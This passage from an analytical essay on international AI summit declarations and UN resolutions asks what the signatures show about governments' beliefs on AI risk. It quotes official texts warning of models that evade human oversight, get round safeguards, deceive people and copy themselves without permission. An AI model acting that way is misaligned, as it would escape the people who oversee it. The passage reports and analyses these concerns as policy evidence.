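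Both sentences describe what is possible, and neither gives a probability or a date. A government that puts the chance of a disaster from uncontrolled AI this century at one in three could honestly endorse "may arise", and so could one that puts it at one in ten thousand. Only a government that thought such a disaster impossible would have to object, and few officials would rule it out for a technology they do not fully understand.

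The word "or" weakens the first sentence further, because a government that feared only misuse could sign it honestly. "Either deliberate or unintentional" has the same effect in the second sentence. "Catastrophic" is not attached to the clause about control, and a catastrophe could come from an engineered pathogen or from an error in a system that runs a power grid. The declaration also gives no scale for "catastrophic" and does not mention extinction. Silicon UK reported that the countries agreed on a potentially catastrophic risk "to humanity", a phrase the signatories did not use.

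The signatories express a feeling about these dangers only once, when they write that they are "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, two fields already familiar to security ministries. They call it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the risks and of actions to address them, but they do not call the actions themselves urgent.

The promises are similarly loose. The signatories resolve to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, to keep talking and to meet again in 2024. They resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI. "As appropriate" or "where appropriate" occurs five times. Countries are to build their own policies, which "may differ based on national circumstances". Companies developing frontier models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but governments only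 "encourage" them to be open about their plans. The declaration requires no tests, sets no limit on models' capabilities, and does not mention military AI.

The clause is still some evidence of governments' official positions. A government that found the worry about losing control of AI ridiculous, or feared that any mention of it would alarm investors, could have asked Britain to remove the clause. The clause survived, so 28 governments were at least willing to endorse a declaration that included a hedged reference to the risk. That makes loss of control a respectable subject for diplomats, but it is very little evidence of how likely any government privately thought it was.

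British accounts of the summit used firmer language than the declaration. The chair's summary reports that participants recognised "loss of control", together with misuse and sudden leaps in capability, as "particularly pressing", and the statement to Parliament a week later repeated this. A few sentences later, both documents report that participants "expressed a range of views" about which risks should come first. The British government wrote both documents, so "particularly pressing" is good evidence of what it wanted to say but poor evidence of the views of India or Brazil.

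Endorsing the Bletchley Declaration could also require little of a government. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, according to a note below the list of names on the UK government's web page. By then the summit had been over for almost a year and there was nothing left to negotiate.

### China's signature and China's own words

China's signature on the declaration attracted the most attention, and Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had taken a political risk by inviting China. His predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to him before the summit asking him to reconsider the invitation and stressing the need to work with allies, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023). Sunak answered in a speech that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. After the declaration came out, he told reporters that some people had said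 he shouldn't invite China and others that he would never reach an agreement with it, and that "both were wrong", according to Reuters' *China took part in leaders' AI meeting* (2023).

Sunak had staked some of his reputation on China signing, so he had a reason to accept softer wording. China may therefore have had more influence over the text than most other signatories, though the British accounts don't show whether it used that influence.

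China's delegate, Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister of science and technology, offered to "enhance our dialogue and communication in AI safety" and said that countries of any size had "equal rights to develop and use AI", according to the official translation quoted by Reuters. Henshall cites Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who took the second remark as a reference to American limits on chip exports, which the US government had tightened on 17 October, two weeks before the summit. The University of Southampton's *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) reports that Wu also spoke about the unintended harms of frontier models. That is the closest he came to the control clause, although an unintended harm can also be an ordinary accident.

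*China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), a report from Bletchley by the state news agency Xinhua, says the Chinese delegation described the governance of AI as bearing on "the fate of all of humanity" and called for stronger management of technological risks. The delegation also asked for more influence for developing countries and promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had launched on 18 October. The report does not mention the Bletchley Declaration.

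In its own statements, China put the right to develop AI and a greater say for poorer countries alongside safety. Drexel suggested to Henshall that China's leaders might support strict international safety measures if they thought American export limits had made it impossible to keep up, because such measures would slow the United States. He also thought that talking about safety might buy China time. If China had mainly wanted to slow the Americans, its delegation would probably have dwelt on catastrophe, as a government does in the Crawford–Sobel model when it wants a rival to be more cautious. Wu did not do so in the published accounts, though he may have held back because strict rules would have bound Chinese companies too.

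The word "control" makes Chinese statements easy to misread in English. CGTN (2023), China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences, reported that China had agreed with other countries to "jointly control the risk posed by" AI. There, "control" means governments managing a risk, whereas the Bletchley clause is about whether people can control the AI system itself. *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023), from Hong Kong's public broadcaster RTHK, has a headline much closer to the Bletchley meaning, but the phrase it quotes from Wu, "people-centred approach", is very vague.

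A Chinese translation of the declaration would be the ideal comparison, since a translator has to pick one word for "control". The nearest substitute is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China wrote alone and which exists in Chinese and English. In the Shanghai government's copy of the Chinese text, China calls on countries to keep improving the safety, reliability, controllability (可控性) and fairness of AI technology. Controllability is a broad term here, and could describe either a model that obeys its operator or one that keeps to the state's rules.

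The Initiative and the declaration are closer on uncertainty. The English version of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) refers to "unpredictable risks", and the Chinese phrase means risks that are hard to foresee. At Bletchley, the signatories described the capabilities of frontier models as "hard to predict". China had therefore already said in its own name, two weeks before Bletchley, that AI was hard to predict and ought to be controllable. Endorsing the declaration changed its position very little, so an observer learns little from the signature that wasn't already in the Initiative.

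Chinese official media left out the strongest parts of the declaration. Tang's article gives the definition of frontier AI almost in full, but omits the clause about control and the sentence about catastrophic harm. It does quote Věra Jourová of the European Commission using the word "catastrophic" in explaining why China had to be involved. In *China Daily*, Gale and Xing (2023) attribute the idea of a threat to humanity's existence to "some scientists". They also present "shared agreement and responsibility" as the countries' pledge, but the phrase comes from the British press release, not the declaration. These are English-language reports for foreign readers, so they are better evidence of how China wanted to appear abroad than of what its officials told one another.

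China's embassy in London kept to the same priorities. On 11 November, ten days after the declaration, Ambassador Zheng Zeguang published an article in *The Times* on China's view of AI governance. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary, *Chinese Ambassador to the UK Zheng Zeguang Publishes an Article* (2023), presents President Xi Jinping's Initiative as the main statement of that view.

### The second day

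China's absence from the agreement of 2 November is easier to interpret than its presence in the declaration. The agreement covered testing new AI models, before and after release, for dangers to national security and public safety. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, presented it as an agreement between companies and "like-minded governments". The statement itself describes governments working with others that have "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". A government could be very afraid of AI and still not meet those criteria.

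Early reports conflict on whether China took part in the second day's talks. Reuters wrote on 2 November that Chinese representatives were not included. The next day, according to The Japan Times (2023), China's science ministry said Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on the Thursday, though Britain had not listed him and he was missing from the official photograph. Britain declined to explain why. Reuters reported that China's ministry declined to say why China had not backed the testing statement.

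China did support one product of the second day. The UK government said that the countries represented at Bletchley agreed to back a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, to be led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to the chair's summary, all countries in attendance supported it. So China joined the general warning and the scientific study, but stayed out of an arrangement in which governments and companies would test models and share some of the results. This division matches the sensitivity of the information more closely than any disagreement about the danger.

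### Early verdicts on Bletchley

Sunak called the declaration "a landmark achievement" because the greatest AI powers had agreed on the urgency of understanding the risks. The text supports this claim, which is narrower than it sounds. His government went further in Parliament, saying that the signatories represented a majority of the world's population and economy. This is true of the governments that signed, but the people of those countries had no part in the agreement.

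Supporters of the summit mostly valued the fact that it had happened. Cuéllar (2023), who headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and had attended the summit, conceded in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* that Britain had not "come close to solving every policy problem". But he thought the delegates had begun to work out how to balance risk management with innovation. Robert Trager, the scholar of diplomatic signals, told Henshall that the United States and China could cooperate on AI without becoming friends, as Washington and Moscow had during the Cold War when both supported the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

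Drexel disagreed, pointing to the new chip restrictions and saying that anyone who saw the two countries "coming together on AI" at the summit was missing the larger picture. He added that American diplomats often complained that China put its rivalry with the United States ahead of shared problems such as climate change. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* found the declaration less important than the disagreements around it and the lack of steps towards regulation.

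Specialists complained in opposite directions about how the declaration balanced present and future dangers. The Science Media Centre, a British organisation that collects scientists' reactions for journalists, published comments from one expert who thought deepfakes in elections and biased training data were more urgent than the "possible, but still distant" risks of artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). In *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a discussion on a forum popular with people who worry about AI catastrophe, one participant graded the text "maybe B+" and noted that it stopped short of mentioning AI takeover. The declaration covers several dangers in the same sentence, which invites both complaints. Cambridge researchers, in CSER's *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, welcomed its references to human rights, fairness and privacy. They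 also warned that nobody yet knew how to guarantee the safety of AI systems that can take many kinds of action in open-ended settings, and one of them asked governments and companies to give independent researchers the resources to work on the problem.

### The three Seoul texts

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced three texts, which the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces together.

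The leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed the first text, the Seoul Declaration. Its theme is that safety, innovation and inclusivity are "interrelated goals". The leaders support creating or expanding AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test AI models. They acknowledge the work of the UN, the G7 group of rich democracies and other organisations, and look forward to the next summit in France. The declaration refers to the "broad range of risks" from AI without describing any of them, and it contains no equivalent of Bletchley's clauses on control or catastrophic harm.

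The same leaders endorsed the annex, a statement of intent on the science of AI safety. They intend to build on one another's research and hope to form an international network. Steps "may include" sharing information about the capabilities and risks of models, monitoring accidents, and creating tests jointly, but the leaders do not commit to any particular step.

The third text, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, lists the names of 27 countries and the EU and contains the most detailed warnings. Ministers recognise that "severe risks" could come from a model that helps non-state actors develop, produce or use chemical or biological weapons. In a separate paragraph, they recognise that such risks could also come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight".

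| | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | "Unintended issues of control" | A model that evades human oversight |
| How it might happen | Not described | Getting round safeguards; manipulation and deception; copying and adapting itself without permission |
| Relation to misuse | In the same sentence, joined by "or" | In a separate paragraph from weapons |
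| Likelihood | Risks "may arise" | Risks "could be posed" |
| Size of the harm | "Serious, even catastrophic" | "Severe" |
| What comes next | Research and further meetings | Research, and work on thresholds for severe risk before the French summit |

The ministers' wording is much more definite than Bletchley's about what the danger is. It is no more confident that the danger will arise, and "severe" is milder than "catastrophic". Bletchley's "issues of control" could have meant a chatbot that gives wrong answers, but a reader can't interpret a model that deceives its supervisors, or copies itself to other computers without permission, as an ordinary software fault. The word "propensity" also implies that a model tends to try such things, whereas a model that is merely able to disable its safeguards might never try.

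Because each danger has its own paragraph, a government that feared only misuse could no longer rely on an "or" between them. To sign honestly, it had to accept that AI evading oversight was also a possible source of severe harm. The ministers also acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of highly capable models that can act on their own. "Necessity" is a stronger word than any in the corresponding part of the Bletchley Declaration.

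The practical commitments remained modest. Ministers planned to share methods and test data "as appropriate" and to work with companies and researchers on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They aimed to develop proposals before the French summit. They accepted a role in managing the risks of frontier models that are "commercially or publicly available", which excludes models that an army or intelligence service keeps for itself. The paragraph on weapons covers only non-state actors, so no minister had to describe their own government as a possible source of the danger.

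### Did the words decide who signed?

The Bletchley Declaration listed 28 countries and the Seoul Ministerial Statement listed 27. Brazil, China and Ireland were missing from the ministerial list, and Mexico and New Zealand were new. China was also missing from the Seoul leaders' list. The published texts give no reason for these absences.

One explanation is that some governments declined to sign specific wording because they didn't believe it. On this account, "issues of control" was vague enough for everyone at Bletchley, but the doubters declined to sign when the Seoul text described models deceiving people and replicating themselves. If this were right, the Seoul signatures would be much better evidence of belief than the Bletchley ones.

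The lists do not fit this explanation well. More specific wording should attract fewer countries, but at Seoul the specific ministerial text listed 27 countries and the vague leaders' text listed ten. Those ten were also on the ministerial list, so their leaders were not avoiding strong language. They were the G7 members (the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) plus Australia, South Korea and Singapore. The same ten countries and the EU appear in the UK government's statement on safety testing from the second day at Bletchley, more than six months earlier. The group was set before anyone had negotiated the Seoul texts, which strongly suggests that the leaders' list shows who was invited.

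That group looks like a set of governments that the hosts considered both friendly and useful for testing AI. Alliances alone don't explain it, because Spain and the Netherlands are close American allies and were at Bletchley but weren't in the group, while Singapore was in it without having a defence treaty with the United States. Alliances don't explain the ministerial list either, which includes India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

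If only half of the 28 Bletchley governments had believed that an AI model might evade human oversight, and the new paragraph in the Seoul ministerial statement had reliably deterred the rest, about 14 of them would have signed it. But 25 did, so either nearly all of them held the belief or the paragraph deterred very few of those that didn't. The second seems more likely, because most of the signatories had no company building frontier models and the paragraph therefore required nothing of them.

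The three countries that dropped off the list don't look like a group of sceptics either. Ireland belongs to the EU, whose representative signed. The ministers' preamble bases the text on the discussion at their session, so a country could be missing simply because it sent nobody. If a minister from Brazil or China heard the discussion and withheld a signature, that would be more reason to read the absence as scepticism, but we can't tell from the list alone whether that happened.

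China may be missing from the Seoul lists for reasons other than disbelief in the risks. Its own Initiative already asked for controllable AI, so the paragraph on human oversight is not the most obvious obstacle. Ministers also endorsed independent evaluations of frontier models and cooperation between safety institutes, which would mean letting outsiders into a sensitive industry. The leaders' text commits its signatories to "protect and promote democratic values" and supports a code of conduct that began in the G7, to which China does not belong. Britain and South Korea may also have preferred a group without China, as Britain did on the second day at Bletchley. China signed the Paris summit text in February 2025, according to RTHK (2025), so it was not refusing AI summit texts on principle. The Seoul lists are therefore weak evidence of China's private assessment of loss of control.

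The American signature on the ministerial statement is more informative than most of the others because the United States had the leading AI companies, and signing gave their critics a government-endorsed description of models that deceive people and escape supervision. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90 per cent of worried governments in that position would sign, and 60 per cent of unworried ones. An observer who had put the chance that the administration was worried at 30 per cent would raise it to 39 per cent. For a government with no AI industry, the figures might be 95 and 90 per cent, and the estimate would rise only to 31 per cent. Neither change is large, and the first applies only to the administration that signed. Nine months later, under a new president, the United States did not sign the Paris text, and neither did Britain, which had co-chaired the Seoul summit.

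## Why did the United States and Britain refuse to sign at Paris, then sign at New Delhi?

France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The new name reflected a change in purpose. According to *France’s AI Action Summit*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, President Emmanuel Macron wanted to present AI as an opportunity, and the summit's main themes were investment, culture, the environment and access for poorer countries. More than 1,000 people from more than 100 countries attended, whereas Britain had capped its summit at 100 people from 30 countries.

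### What the Paris text contains

Officials had all but fixed the wording of the joint statement before any leader reached Paris, and the governments that refused to sign had had time to read it. *Leaked*, an article from the AI policy news site Transformer, printed a draft dated 30 January. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the version that EU officials circulated a week later, differs from that draft by one rewritten sentence and a footnote. EU governments approved their endorsement by written procedure, which opened on 5 February and closed the next evening with every delegation in favour, according to the Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

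One of the signatories' six priorities is "ensuring AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", where "safe" is one of seven adjectives. In a short paragraph on "Trust and Safety", they commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note" the voluntary commitments launched there, and promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", mainly false or manipulated content. The word "risk" appears nowhere else. The signatories are more concrete about other subjects: a platform for AI projects in the public interest, an observatory on AI's energy use, and a network of observatories on jobs.

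The New Delhi declaration leaves out everything that made the earlier texts interesting as evidence of what governments believe about catastrophic risk. It has no equivalent of Bletchley's clauses on control and catastrophic harm, or of Seoul's paragraph on models that evade human oversight. It also contains neither the thresholds for severe risk that ministers at Seoul had hoped to propose by then nor any plan for setting them, as Transformer pointed out. Herbie Bradley, who had worked at Britain's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft "says effectively nothing except for platitudes".

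France wrote the draft, so the omissions are mainly evidence about France. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for Macron, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was no evidence for them, according to Transformer. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, describes organisers holding the discussion of a major AI safety report in a back room, while companies presented their safety frameworks in hotels around the city. Yet fifteen months earlier, under the same president, France had endorsed a text that used the word "catastrophic". Either the French government changed its mind or one of the two texts did not accurately reflect its views.

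The omissions are very weak evidence of what the other signatories believed, because signing a text that leaves out a danger doesn't show what a government thinks of that danger. Nothing suggests that Japan or Canada stopped worrying about loss of control between May 2024 and February 2025.

Sources count the signatories differently. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* gives 60 countries, CSIS gives 61 countries and regional blocs, and *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says* (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025) gives 58 countries plus the EU and the African Union. The list probably grew between reports, since the French presidency said that more countries might join within hours. China, India, Germany, Japan, Australia and Canada all signed. CSIS's figure of more than 100 countries represented at the summit covers companies, academics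 and campaigners as well as officials, so it doesn't show that some 40 governments declined. But RUSI reports that several other countries from the Bletchley process also didn't sign, though the press focused on the United States and Britain.

### Britain's stated reason

On the day, a British government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the text, but that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not go far enough into "harder questions around national security". Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Ministers have since repeated this explanation almost word for word, Lord Vallance in a written answer on 26 February, reproduced in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, and Twycross (2025) in a letter to a fellow peer in July. The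 repetition adds no evidence, because officials were evidently copying an agreed line.

Objections to the Paris statement had some basis. A footnote in the EU's copy limits it to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". The earlier texts had also left out military AI, but they covered cybersecurity and biological weapons, which worry security ministries, and the Paris text covers neither. Still, Britain's prime minister had endorsed the Seoul leaders' declaration, which described no particular risk either.

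Unnamed sources gave a different reason. A person close to the government told the Financial Times, in *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, that the wording was "too restrictive". A government source also objected to specific language that Britain had not been able to amend, according to PYMNTS, an American business-news site. These complaints fit badly with the official one, that the text had too little in it. Both could be true of different sentences, but the government has not published the sentences it objected to. In April 2025 Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked Vallance which words Britain had wanted to remove. He offered to write to her with "the precise details", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement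 the government disagreed with.

### Did Britain follow Washington?

Many observers thought Britain had simply followed the United States. The Times, in *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, wrote that Downing Street "appears to have sided with Washington". In the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment*, an academic attributed the refusal to "strategic alignment with the US" and to Britain's existing preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. These are inferences from the outcome, and none of the accounts cites a document or named official confirming that Britain refused because the United States did.

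A British government spokesperson told the BBC of the refusal to sign at Paris, "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest." The next morning another minister, Alex Norris, said the same on the radio station LBC, according to LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was 'based on what's best'* (2025). The prime minister's spokesperson went further and told reporters that the government was "not aware of the US reasons or position", according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*.

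That last claim is hard to accept as it stands. City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* reports that American unease about the wording was already public. The day before the refusals, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told Politico that Britain was "in negotiations" over the text and called the United States an "unignorable force". Perhaps the spokesperson meant only that Washington had given London no formal explanation. A false or careless denial would not prove that Britain followed the Americans, but it would make the rest of the official account less credible.

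Japan, Australia and Canada depend on the United States for their security at least as much as Britain does, and all three signed, so the alliance did not oblige anyone to refuse. But Britain had another motive, because its government was courting American AI investment. Matt Warman, a former digital minister who had become head of UKAI, a trade association for AI businesses, told The Times that Britain was right to do all it could to attract that investment. Before the summit, Bradley had also told Transformer that if the United States did not sign, Britain "should strongly consider also declining". A government could reasonably think, whatever its view of the dangers, that a statement on AI governance is worth less to its signatories without the country that has most of the leading companies.

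### America's unstated reasons

The United States gave no formal reason for refusing to sign. Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* reports that the US government did not immediately explain its refusal, so any account of its motives has to rely on a speech and anonymous officials.

Vice-President JD Vance spoke in the Grand Palais on 11 February, shortly before news of the refusals came out. GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) quotes him as saying, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". His subject was "AI opportunity". He set out four aims: to keep American AI the world's gold standard, to prevent excessive regulation, to keep AI free of ideological bias, and to stop American AI from being made into a tool for censorship. He warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".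 He also criticised the EU's rules on online content and personal data, and told an audience that included China's vice-premier, seated a few yards away, that deals with authoritarian regimes never pay off.

In the passages that reporters quoted, Vance did not mention the Paris statement or say that advanced AI was safe. He ranked growth above precaution. That ranking has some value as evidence because, as with Kennedy at Vienna, saying which of two things matters more reveals something about the speaker's views. Somebody who privately expected a catastrophe would find it harder to say publicly that safety was last year's subject. But Vance was also speaking to American companies and voters who dislike European regulation, and a politician who was worried about AI might have given a similar speech to please them.

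Reports of the American objections come from people on the other side of the talks. An official from a signatory country who attended the negotiations told the Financial Times that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off. The signatories did list "reinforcing international cooperation" in the governance of AI as a priority. The Times reported that Washington had pushed to remove language such as "inclusive and sustainable". RUSI relays a report from the same newspaper that the United States had insisted that the statement not mention existential risk, AI's effect on the environment, or the UN.

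Only the last of these reports, if it is right, mentions catastrophic risk. France had already met the first condition, since the draft of 30 January did not mention existential risk. It did not meet the other two, since the final text refers to General Assembly resolutions and to an observatory on energy use. So the Americans apparently refused over the UN, the environment and inclusivity, and they could have refused for the same reasons even if they were very worried about AI. Their request to leave out existential risk is slightly better evidence of what they believed, but a government may avoid the subject either because it thinks the danger is unreal or because it thinks that talking about it leads to regulation.

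### How far a refusal should move an estimate

The observer from the earlier example put the chance that a government is seriously worried about AI at 30 per cent. Suppose, with invented figures, that worried governments refuse a summit text 5 per cent of the time and unworried ones 15 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.15, or 1/3. A refusal therefore lowers the odds from 3:7 to 1:7 and the estimate from 30 to 12.5 per cent, a much bigger change than a signature produced.

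The calculation assumes that worried governments are more likely to sign. That is reasonable for the Bletchley text, in which governments warned of danger, but much less reasonable for the Paris one. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about catastrophic risk from AI, urged countries not to sign the Paris statement because it was vague and lacked ambition, according to CSIS. If worried governments reject weak texts 15 per cent of the time, as often as unworried ones do, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 30 per cent. If they do so 25 per cent of the time, the estimate rises to about 42 per cent.

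| Worried governments refuse | Unworried governments refuse | Estimate after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 12.5% |
| 15% | 15% | 30% |
| 25% | 15% | 42% |

Which row describes Britain depends on which British account one believes. The official reason belongs in the bottom row, because a government that wants harder questions about national security is asking for a stronger text. Kyle's other statements also fit that row. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee on 29 January, he called the first International AI Safety Report "a landmark moment for international collaboration on AI safety". RUSI quotes him as saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". The phrase "too restrictive" belongs in the top row, as does the welcome from UKAI, which hoped that the refusal meant more pragmatic policies and close work with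 American partners. If Britain was mainly keeping in step with Washington, the middle row applies, because a government could have had that motive whether or not it was worried about AI.

An observer who can't choose between these accounts should end up close to 30 per cent. The British refusal shows that the government was prepared to annoy France over a non-binding text, and that it doesn't sign such texts automatically. It doesn't show that Britain had become less worried about AI since Bletchley. Commentators sometimes link the refusal to the renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute a few days later, but the new name fits both the hawkish and the relaxed reading.

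If the reporting is accurate, the American refusal should move the estimate even less. If an administration that strongly dislikes UN and inclusivity language would refuse such a text 80 per cent of the time when worried about AI and 90 per cent of the time when not, the refusal would lower the estimate only from 30 to about 28 per cent. Vance's speech is better evidence of the administration's views than the missing signature.

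### New Delhi

India held the next summit in February 2026 and announced the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact on Saturday 21 February. The National (2026), a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, counted 86 countries and two international organisations among its first endorsers. Some headlines, including that of Bhavsar (2026), *AI Impact Summit 2026*, gave the total as 88 countries. Within days Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, bringing the total to 91 countries and organisations, according to Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). *Delhi declaration on AI impact adopted*, a report in the Indian newspaper Daily Excelsior, lists the United States, China, Britain, Russia and France among the endorsers. No earlier summit's text had as many endorsers, and Russia was not on the Bletchley list.

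The New Delhi declaration has seven parts, which the Indian government calls pillars. They cover access to AI resources, economic growth and social good, "secure and trusted AI", science, social empowerment, skills, and energy and infrastructure. According to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, the signatories describe the text as voluntary and non-binding, and it refers to voluntary principles and "playbooks" on workforce training and on infrastructure. It opens with a Sanskrit motto that Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, an Indian government information page, translates as "Welfare for all, Happiness for all".

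| Subject | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI; risks to "information integrity" | "Secure and trusted AI", one pillar of seven |
| Cooperation | "Coordination in international governance" | Cooperation "respecting national sovereignty" |
| Access | An end to "digital divides" | "Democratising AI resources" |
| Energy | AI "sustainable for people and the planet" | "Resilient, efficient and innovative" AI systems |

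The two texts contain about equally little on safety. The New Delhi heading keeps "secure" and a version of "trustworthy" but drops "safe", and none of the pillars is about losing control of AI or about catastrophic harm. The changes on the points that reportedly annoyed the Americans all move toward the American position. A clause about national sovereignty reassures a government that dislikes multilateral rules, and an administration hostile to environmental policy can accept the word "efficient". India kept the theme of sharing AI's benefits widely, which is close to the inclusivity that Washington had disliked at Paris, but presented it as a matter of access and economic growth.

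Britain's decision to sign at New Delhi is also a test of its explanation for refusing at Paris. If Britain refused because the Paris text was vague on governance and avoided national security, it should have had the same objections to a voluntary text on skills, energy and social good. Perhaps the paragraphs on secure AI gave British negotiators something they had asked for, or perhaps ministers disliked the criticism they had received after Paris. Britain also had a new minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, who took the job in September 2025 and travelled to New Delhi, according to a UK Parliament transcript. But the simplest explanation that fits both decisions is that Britain preferred to be on the same side as the United States, which refused in 2025 and signed in 2026.

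### Belief, administration or wording?

At the four summits the United States signed, signed, refused and signed. Britain did the same.

| Summit | US president | British government | Most serious danger in the text | Both signed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Biden | Conservative | "Catastrophic" harm | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Biden | Conservative | Models that evade human oversight | Yes |
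| Paris, 2025 | Trump | Labour | Damage to "information integrity" | No |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Trump | Labour | None named in the seven pillars | Yes |

The strength of the warning did not decide whether the United States signed, since it endorsed the two strongest warnings and one of the two weakest. The texts also don't show that belief in the danger decided its signatures. That would mean the United States was worried in 2024, unworried in early 2025 and worried again a year later, when it signed a text with hardly any warning in it.

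The change of administration explains well why the United States signed at Seoul but not at Paris. Joe Biden's government had sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI in March 2024, so references to the UN would hardly have kept it from signing. Donald Trump's government took office three weeks before the Paris summit with other priorities. But the same administration refused in February 2025 and signed in February 2026, so a change of president can't explain the second switch. Changes in wording can explain it, at least in part, because the host decided whether to include the phrases the administration wouldn't accept. France kept them, perhaps because it valued them more than an American signature, while India offered a text that Washington could sign without giving up anything it had said in Paris. The United States may also have wanted to please India for reasons unrelated to AI,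 which neither government would have put in a communiqué.

A better sign of American views from the same month is that the United States declined to support the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, as Yoshua Bengio, who led the report, confirmed before the New Delhi summit. Countries had agreed at Bletchley to back the report, and the United States had supported the first edition, published in full in January 2025. The second came out in February 2026, just before the summit. Britain backed it, and 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The nations included Brazil, China, France, India, Japan and Kenya (Bengio 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

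Backing the report commits a government to little. The panel gave only technical feedback, and Bengio and colleagues stress that the independent experts had full discretion over the contents, so China did not endorse any finding by nominating a panel member. A nomination does show that a government thought the subject worth an expert's time. Brazil, China and Ireland, the three countries that dropped off the list at Seoul, all nominated a member, which is another reason to doubt that they left because they thought the dangers were imaginary.

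In the same month, the American government signed a declaration about sharing the benefits of AI, which had almost nothing to do with risk, and withheld support from a scientific report devoted entirely to the risks. Withholding support is the better evidence of its views on AI risk, and it suggests that the administration gave the risk little weight or did not want to be seen giving it weight. But an administration that generally disliked international bodies might have withheld support from a report on any subject.

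## What do UN General Assembly resolutions on civilian AI show about risk beliefs?

A summit host can choose whom to invite and can publish a declaration even if a few countries don't sign, but any of the UN General Assembly's 193 members can ask for a vote on a resolution. A resolution that passes without a vote has therefore got past many more possible objectors than a summit declaration has, though its sponsors usually have to soften it first. Three resolutions on civilian AI passed this way between March 2024 and August 2025, but in 2026 members began to vote on opposite sides.

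### Two resolutions in 2024

The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), usually called resolution 78/265, covers AI only "in the non-military domain". The Assembly handles weapons in separate texts, which its members have been much more willing to vote on. The American draft of resolution 78/265, dated 11 March 2024, listed the United States and 54 other sponsors, but not China. According to the Morning Star, a British newspaper, 123 countries, including China, had co-sponsored the resolution when the Assembly adopted it ten days later.

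Resolution 78/265 is mostly about development. The Assembly's first decision in it is to "bridge" the divides between countries that have AI and countries that don't. Its list of risks starts with slower progress towards the UN's development goals, continues with inequality, bias, discrimination, false information and threats to privacy, and ends with "accidents and compound threats from malicious actors". The list doesn't include catastrophe or loss of control. The Assembly attributes the risks to "improper or malicious" design, development, deployment and use, so each one involves somebody building or using a system badly. A model that deceives its developers could count as improper design, but few delegates would have thought of that when they read the phrase.

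The Assembly encourages "human oversight", but the examples it gives are reviews of automated decisions and redress for the people they harm. This would help, for example, a bank customer who wants a person to review a refused loan. The Assembly mentions "advanced" AI systems once, in a clause that encourages sharing information about benefits and risks. Its firmest request is that states "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with human rights law. This asks more of governments than the Bletchley Declaration did, but it concerns a different danger.

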